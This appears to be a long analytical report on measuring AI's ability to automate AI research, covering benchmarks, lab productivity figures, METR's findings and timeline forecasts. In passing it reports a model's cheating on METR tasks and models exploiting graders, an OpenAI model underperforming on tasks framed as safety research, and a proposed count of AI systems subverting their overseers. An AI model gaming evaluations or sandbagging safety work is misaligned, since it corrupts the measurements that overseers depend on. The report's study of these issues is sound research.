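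Of 415 experiments, the judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of, according to the reviewing models. Five experiments cost about $15 to $24 to propose and run, so this is a respectable yield. Models differed a great deal, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of all the proposals of this kind.

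The agents were less good at choosing. An agent's top choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first was the favourite about as often. Agents tend to write down the obvious experiments first. The first on the list matched a standard follow-up in 61% of cases, compared with 35% for the fifth. An agent that follows its own ranking will therefore often use its budget on an experiment that others would run too.

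Models made all of these judgements, and no human researchers ranked the same experiments. That matters because Baig and colleagues found that models often disagree with experienced researchers about which proposals are better. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to order them carefully.

### Predicting without explaining

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents understand what they find. The agents received puzzling observations from fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and computer science, and ran experiments, mostly in simulators, to find the mechanism behind them. The team measured how well each proposed mechanism predicted new data and how many scientific insights it supported.

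| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |

The comparison favours people, because the team based many of the insight questions on what scientists had already discovered, and each agent had only four hours. But the agents came close to the scientists on prediction in that time, so the larger gap in insights probably reflects a real weakness. On a fusion problem, Fable 5.1 noticed that a result might be an artefact of the simulation, but it did not run the test that would have shown whether it was.

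On two problems, Geng and colleagues also gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance. The insight part of its score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. So the model could explain considerably more when told what was worth explaining, which researchers normally have to decide for themselves.

### What AI has proved

AI models can produce important new ideas, as their 2026 results in mathematics and theoretical computer science show, although these tests alone might suggest otherwise.

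In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a square grid. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that do. Hardly anyone had tried some of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier, but according to vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had put this one in a list of the top ten a month before it was solved, partly to show that some Erdős problems were hard.

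The Riemann hypothesis says where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of these zeros known to lie in the predicted place from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. An AI-assisted proof of the whole hypothesis appeared in November.

Issue-fixing scores did not show that models could answer open research questions. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly all of the repaired tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and it could have done so whether or not models of its generation could settle a famous conjecture.

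### What was new in the 3SUM algorithm

The clearest example is a pair of results about how fast a computer can solve two standard problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. After decades without a substantial improvement on either problem, computer scientists hypothesized that none was possible, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. It solves 3SUM in about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about *n*<sup>2.9995</sup>.

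Much of the argument was already in the literature. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both problems into a problem about multiplying two matrices. The first matrix has *N* rows and *D* columns, and the second has *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is far smaller than *N*. Their product has *N*² entries, but the task is to compute at most *N*²/√*D* of them, which can be anywhere in the product.

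There were two known ways to do this. One computes each wanted entry separately, which takes about *D* steps per entry and *N*²√*D* in total. The other, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, computes the whole product in roughly *N*² steps, though most of the entries are unwanted. Like Strassen's method, Coppersmith's splits a large multiplication into smaller ones and keeps splitting until only single multiplications are left. Each split follows an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

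Claude's algorithm follows only the branches that lead to wanted entries. The crucial step was proving that this saves work, because each entry depends on many leaves and a large set of entries could have depended on almost all of them. With Schönhage's identity, each entry has one leaf of its own but shares its other leaves with many other entries. The wanted entries therefore depend on only about *N*²/*D*<sup>1/18</sup> leaves in total, which is eventually less than the *N*² steps that once seemed unavoidable.

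Any exponent below 2 is enough for a refutation, but the practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 removes less than 2% of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that saving.

Claude took the splitting, the identity and the conversions from earlier work. It added the pruning of this particular tree and the proof that few leaves remain. The idea of pruning was not entirely new, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. But no existing source supplied the step that made it work, and two leading experts had looked for something like it, so it counts as new derivation in the sense used here. A strict judge might still rate it "modified" on TasteVal's scale, so the absence of "invented" solutions in TasteVal doesn't rule out ideas of this quality.

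Others soon built on the result. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared within the month. In November, two papers refuted a related hypothesis about finding tightly connected groups in networks whose links can join three or more points. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, credits the result almost entirely to AI, specifically to a long chat with GPT-6 Astra and refinement by Claude Opus 5.5. For *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), the researchers suggested an algebraic approach to ChatGPT 6 Pro, which found the main result "with a little encouragement". Publicly available models can therefore do such work, at least when people have chosen the problem and a recent breakthrough has shown that similar problems can be solved.

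### Checking a proof and checking an experiment

An AI model can make many mistakes while searching for a proof without much harm, because a wrong proof is fairly easy to reject. Claude verified the main results of the 3SUM paper in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of an argument. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says that its agents took about 88 hours to find the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that translating the answer into Lean and verifying it took another 17. The search produced about 130 billion tokens of output, most of which nobody had to read. That many tokens would cost around $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

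Experiments don't offer such an exact check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has 1,000 ideas for improving a training method and only one works. Its test passes 80% of ideas that work and 5% of those that don't. The agent will probably keep the good idea and about 50 bad ones, whereas an exact check would pass only the good one.

The agent can retest whatever passed. Two more rounds would remove nearly all of the bad ideas, and the good one would have about an even chance of surviving. Few retests are needed, so noise by itself is manageable. The first round takes the most GPU time because it has to test all 1,000 ideas.

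Retesting doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The personality agent would have gotten the same misleading answer however often it repeated its word counts. Likewise, retesting a small model will show the same gain every time, even if the gain disappears in a large one. Catching errors like these requires questioning the test itself, which the agents in the shadow evaluation rarely did effectively.

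AI reviewers might one day check research papers as Lean checks proofs. In the shadow evaluation, they raised many of the same objections as the graders, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. The reviewers also listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight.

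Before any model attempted the Riemann hypothesis or 3SUM, generations of experts had also agreed that these problems mattered and stated exactly what would count as a solution. No one had done this for the personality question, so the agent had to decide which traits to study, how to measure them and what result would be worth publishing. The graders marked it down on all three.

The two bodies of evidence also differ in reporting, models and budgets. Companies announce the conjectures their models settle and say much less about those they fail to settle, so the announcements can't be used to calculate a success rate. Kirgis and colleagues reported failures as well as successes. Some of the mathematical results came from internal models, and the Navier–Stokes search cost about two thousand times as much as a shadow evaluation's budget for model use. Part of the contrast between the proofs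 and the rejected papers may therefore be due to differences in models and spending rather than the difference between mathematics and AI research. Nobody has published a shadow evaluation of a model like the one that disproved Erdős's conjecture.

Some AI research does resemble mathematics. A faster way to multiply matrices can be proved correct, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress wherever a quick measurement can confirm that a system has become more efficient. The question of what gives a language model its personality is at the other extreme, because researchers first have to agree on what an answer would look like. A new optimizer such as Muon falls in between. An agent can measure its effect on a small model within minutes, but testing whether it also works on a large one requires an expensive training run.

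## Do measurements inside AI laboratories agree with the benchmarks?

Anthropic and OpenAI can compare benchmark scores with records of their own researchers working with AI, which outsiders rarely see. Both companies published figures from these records in 2026. The figures are smaller the more directly they measure research itself. At Anthropic, engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code as they did in 2024, researchers estimate that AI makes them about four times as productive, and the models are improving about twice as fast as before.

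### Code written and hours run

Most of the published numbers count activity. The Anthropic figures below come from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the OpenAI figures come from the account of its research that OpenAI published in September.

| Company | Measure | Value in 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May) | Whether anyone needed the code |
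| Anthropic | Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter) | Quality, and all work other than coding |
| Anthropic | Researchers' estimates of their output with AI, compared with no AI | 4 times, the median of 130 answers (March) | People's errors in judging their own speed |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays (mid-August) | Whether the agents succeeded |
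| OpenAI | Median researcher's use of agents | Over $600 a day at public prices (mid-August) | Whether the agents succeeded |
| OpenAI | Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since January 2025 (August) | What the experiments found |

Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had argued in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. AI also writes useful code that nobody would have written by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened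 without Claude, so the company gained the fixes but didn't save four years of work.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays is the agents' total running time, converted into eight-hour days, so a day spent on a dead end counts as much as a day spent finishing the job. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for every day of human work, but running time doesn't measure output. Spending on agents doesn't either. OpenAI reported in another post that median use of its coding agent in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, but the researchers presumably didn't get 56 times as much done. The number of experiments is a slightly better measure of research, but OpenAI points out that its supply of computing power also grew, which would have allowed more experiments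 even without the agents.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its researchers' requests turned out, and the success rate generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic had a Claude model judge coding sessions, counting a session as successful only if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

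Anthropic's figure looks much better than the result on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where the newer Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on only 27% of its runs. Both results can be right. Anthropic's figure is the better guide to how often an engineer is satisfied, but the engineers decide which jobs to hand over and may not notice every fault. ExpertCrowd-SWE combines hard tasks with detailed grading, so it is a better guide to how often a difficult job comes back complete.

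### How much time people save

The estimate of a fourfold productivity gain comes from a poll about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes the true gain in March was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical and calls for credible internal measurements instead.

There are good reasons to doubt the March poll. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions, and noted that its previous research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The March poll had more respondents, but it still asked people to imagine how much they would have produced without AI.

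People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

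METR (2026) has newer data on software developers, but its trial became harder to run as the tools improved, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The trial therefore tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR thought developers were gaining more from AI than in early 2025 but couldn't say reliably how much more. In the small controlled trial by Nadgir and colleagues, which is more recent, reproducing a published result took about twice as long without an agent. That speedup is half what Anthropic's researchers estimated, even though the task suits agents unusually well.

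### From coding speed to project speed

Even a perfect measurement of how much faster people code wouldn't show how much faster they finish projects. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a project's time and becomes five times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. (These numbers are illustrative.) The project now takes

0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68

of its former time, so it goes 1/0.68, or about 1.5, times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the other 60% would remain, and the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

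The same reasoning helps to explain the eightfold increase in code. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, a team that finished 1.7 times as many projects would write 1.7 times as much code. One commenter makes this argument in a discussion of METR researcher Kwa's LessWrong post about Anthropic's figure. The commenter assumes that coding takes up half the time, so output can at most double. For code to increase eightfold with a fixed amount per project, coding would have had to take up at least 87.5% of the engineers' time originally. If it took 40%, each project must now contain nearly five times as much code. Some of that code is presumably extra tests, tools and experiments that improve the research, but counting lines doesn't measure how much they improve it.

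The calculation could also understate the gain, because agents do more than write code. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found notable growth between January and August in technical help and in monitoring experiments while they run. One of its teams stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the output. But OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which are a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for it.

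### The pace of research as a whole

Research also depends on computing power for experiments, and a training run doesn't finish sooner because the researcher wrote the code faster. A company whose staff work four times as fast will therefore improve its models less than four times as fast, but estimates of how much less vary widely. In a passage that Redwood Research quotes, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress by making staff more productive would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood Research reads as about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research guesses that about a fivefold gain would be enough. Given this disagreement, we could infer little about the pace of research even from an accurate staff survey.

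METR tried to measure that pace directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

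Some of that uncertainty comes from the choice of analysis, since different choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which made its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

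*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). This estimate is rough because both numbers are uncertain, and it leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025. A 1.7-fold speedup would be large for an entire company's research, but it is far below eight.

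The estimate can't serve as an independent check on the benchmarks, because it consists of benchmark scores. If developers have got better at training models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, the index will rise even if the models are no more useful for research. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks partly for this reason, but news coverage could easily omit that qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its November follow-up, which describes how unevenly agents perform, lists three research outputs: lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index.

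Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of coding tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend in November and proposed that laboratories use it to set limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. But the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could make its models much better at research during that stage without changing the loss.

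### Who directs the work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and proposes other measures. One is how researchers divide their time, which would replace the invented 40% in the calculation above with a measured figure. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of people. That share should rise as machines take over the work, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. The paper also proposes counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the people in charge of them.

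Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, takes a similar approach. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company wants to distinguish AI that collaborates with people from AI that leads, for instance by deciding the direction of the research. That distinction is much closer to the question of novel problem solving than the share of code that AI writes. But none of the three measures assesses the findings, so they would not show whether AI was leading more of the research but doing it badly.

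### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

The companies' descriptions of their own work fit the pattern in the benchmarks. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal. Similarly, in the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed all the engineering but wrote papers that the graders rejected.

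Anthropic also runs its own tests, which need the same care as public ones. With each new model, it measures how much faster Claude can make code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where the code is already heavily optimised, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5%. A company's real training code is probably closer to the speedrun's code, so the 52-times speed-up shouldn't be read as a gain in Anthropic's research.

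In another internal project, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Again, agents were good at raising a given score, but the gain may not hold at scale.

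Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, then asked various Claude models what they would have done next. In 51% of cases, a judge that could see how each session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 64%. Anthropic warns that this isn't a fair comparison, because it picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. A model that improves on known mistakes half the time could still have much worse judgement than the researchers usually do. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments.

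Whether benchmarks show the same acceleration as measurements inside laboratories depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier on TasteVal began to grow much faster in December 2025, soon after the start of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, but they found no such change in the models' final scores. A high score on a capabilities index also doesn't guarantee that a model can meet an employer's standard. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

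All of these scores measure a model's ability only if it performs as well as it can, but OpenAI found in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on tasks framed as safety research.

### Better access, but an interest in the answer

Only the companies can see what their researchers ask agents to do, which experiments fail and how much computing they use. They also sell the agents, so reporting large numbers helps them advertise. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached a goal that it had set, defined and measured itself. The goal was to build an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

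But Anthropic also has a reason not to overestimate the acceleration, because it has an early warning threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic also said privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence wasn't false, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from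 the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's estimate deserves more weight than the companies' own because METR had seen the private data and took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. Other researchers can't rerun the analysis, though, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

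## What does each kind of benchmark imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on uncertain inputs such as how capable an AI would have to be to do the research, how capable today's models are and how fast they are improving. Benchmarks can supply some of these inputs, but forecasters have to guess the rest. The harm from a misleading score depends on which input it affects.

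### AI 2027 and RE-Bench

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. One of the timeline methods behind it started from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems. The forecasters extrapolated agents' scores to estimate when agents would match the best human experts on these problems. They then listed the gaps between RE-Bench and real work at an AI company, such as larger codebases, slower feedback and several projects running at once. They estimated how long agents would take to close each gap and added these times to the date estimated from RE-Bench to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive.

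RE-Bench could inform only the first part of this sum. The forecasters estimated the gaps by judgement, and they disagreed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a personal median of 2030 when the model's output was December 2028. He wrote in 2026 that 2030 now looked more accurate.

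The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates that real progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. That estimate combines several measures, including how much AI speeds up research and how much public attention AI gets, so it is weak evidence of whether adding gaps to a benchmark was a good method.

### Coding first, then research taste

The group replaced this method in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version estimated when the automated coder would arrive from METR's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

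About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, changed his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He did so because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of a measurement of what automated coding requires. At one doubling every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

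The summer update added two ways to estimate the date. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a doubling time of five months for that quantity, a current uplift of 2 and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks.

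All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The methods are not fully independent, though, because the same few people chose the parameters for each. The group acknowledges that its members may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

Once an automated coder exists, the model turns to research taste. Its forecasters define research effort as taste multiplied by the number of experiments that the company can run. If *T* is taste, *X* is the rate of experiments and *S* is the efficiency of the company's software, then

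growth rate of *S* = *TX* / *S*<sup>β</sup>,

where β describes how much harder each further improvement becomes. With β = 1, for example, doubling the efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort doubles too. AIs gradually replace the researchers whose taste they surpass, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then faster. If taste improves quickly enough, it can outweigh the growing difficulty, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes sooner than the last even without more chips. The group calls this a *taste-only singularity*.

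How quickly AI's research taste improves is a crucial input to these forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, different estimates of it are the biggest reason Lifland and Kokotajlo expect different speeds of progress after coding is automated. Until recently, forecasters had to set this input by judgement.

The resulting dates also hold only if development goes as fast as technology allows. If a government slowed AI companies down, the dates could be wrong even if the benchmarks had no errors.

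### What METR's time horizon measures

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs the AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

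METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. The people METR times are new to the codebase, so they take longer than its regular engineers would.

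METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on five of those. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings of the 16-hour limit. Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder is therefore far outside the range in which anyone has checked the trend.

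Results near a benchmark's limit can depend heavily on the scoring rules. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR published an update in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people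 at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a bias the analysis did not test.

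A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend fitted to models whose horizons were growing through the easier range would overestimate later progress. This shouldn't affect estimates of the most recent growth much, because GPT-5 already had a horizon of over two hours in 2025, and Fithian's curve relating difficulty to human time is nearly straight beyond 30 minutes.

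### How an inflated score changes the date

Suppose a model's true horizon is *H*, automated coding requires a horizon of *R*, and the horizon doubles every *d* months. The time until the horizon reaches *R* is

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*R*/*H*).

If memory, cheating or weak tests make the reported horizon *k* times too long, the forecaster uses *kH* instead and gets

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*R*/*kH*) = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*R*/*H*) − *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*).

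If the horizon doubles every *d* months and is overstated by a factor of *k*, automated coding arrives *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) months later than forecast. With a doubling every four months and a horizon overstated by a factor of four, the delay is 4 × 2 = 8 months. Modest errors in the score hardly change the date because the horizon grows so quickly.

An error in a pass rate must first be converted into a factor on the time horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's success rate falls by 15 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. If memorization adds 10 points, the top of the range estimated for SWE-bench Verified, it lengthens the measured horizon by two-thirds of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.6. METR found that maintainers' reviews lowered scores by 24 points, which would correspond to a factor of about 3.

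| Source of the overstatement | Factor *k* | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Memory worth 10 points | 1.6 | 3 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 5 months |
| Passing patches that maintainers would reject | 3 | 6 months |
| Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success | At least 24 | At least 18 months |

These rough figures suggest that contamination, the most familiar complaint about coding benchmarks, matters less to a forecast than how the graders treat cheating. The delay disappears if the forecaster chose *R* by seeing what models with inflated scores could do at work, because *R* is then inflated too and the two errors cancel.

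An overstatement that grows is more serious than a constant one, because it makes the trend wrong as well as the starting point. Suppose the reported horizon doubles every four months, so it grows eightfold in a year, while the overstatement factor *k* doubles. The true horizon then grows only fourfold, doubling every six months. If automated coding is ten doublings away, it will take 60 months instead of 40. This error increases with the distance to the milestone, whereas a constant overstatement causes the same delay at any distance.

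Benchmark scores could plausibly overstate models' abilities by a growing amount. Newer models may have memorised more of the tasks or become better at exploiting graders, and developers may train them on problems increasingly similar to the benchmark's. Private tasks and fixed grading give some protection against this growth, even if the scores are too high by a constant amount.

The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning to estimate uplift. In surveys of Anthropic staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. If employees overestimated uplift by the same factor in both surveys, the estimated growth rate would still be right. But the first survey covered heavy users of Claude Code and the second covered a different group, so the bias may well have changed.

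### When the test leaves out a skill

The formula fails if automated research requires a skill that the tasks don't include. Even an accurate horizon can then lead to the wrong forecast date. For example, a model might be able to write any program but unable to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. On a suite of only coding tasks, its horizon could grow from a week to a year without the model getting any closer to running a research programme, and dividing the horizon by some *k* wouldn't correct the forecast.

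Coding ability and this missing skill might improve together. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, but similar exponential trends across domains. If both horizons double every four months, the weaker skill is only about 21 to 27 months behind, and a forecaster can add that time to the forecast. Forecasters can't make this correction for a skill whose rate of improvement nobody has measured.

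Whether a model succeeds depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Of the METR tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A single time horizon averages over these differences.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon is closer to hours or days. A model could therefore have a 50% horizon far longer than a year on such tasks and still be unable to replace a company's engineers.

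The AI Futures Project concedes that it's unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, which is partly why it added uplift. Uplift would reflect a missing skill, since researchers wouldn't get much faster if agents kept failing at an essential step. But the forecasters also assume that AI will eventually do every coding task at least as well as people, because they find a permanent human advantage unrealistic. That assumption seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish when AI will gain the last skills.

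### Putting TasteVal into the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of the model's guesses about taste with a measurement. On TasteVal, which compares how efficiently models and experts use experimental compute, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since December 2025. Kokotajlo's parameters implied a doubling for about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with the faster rate:

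| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

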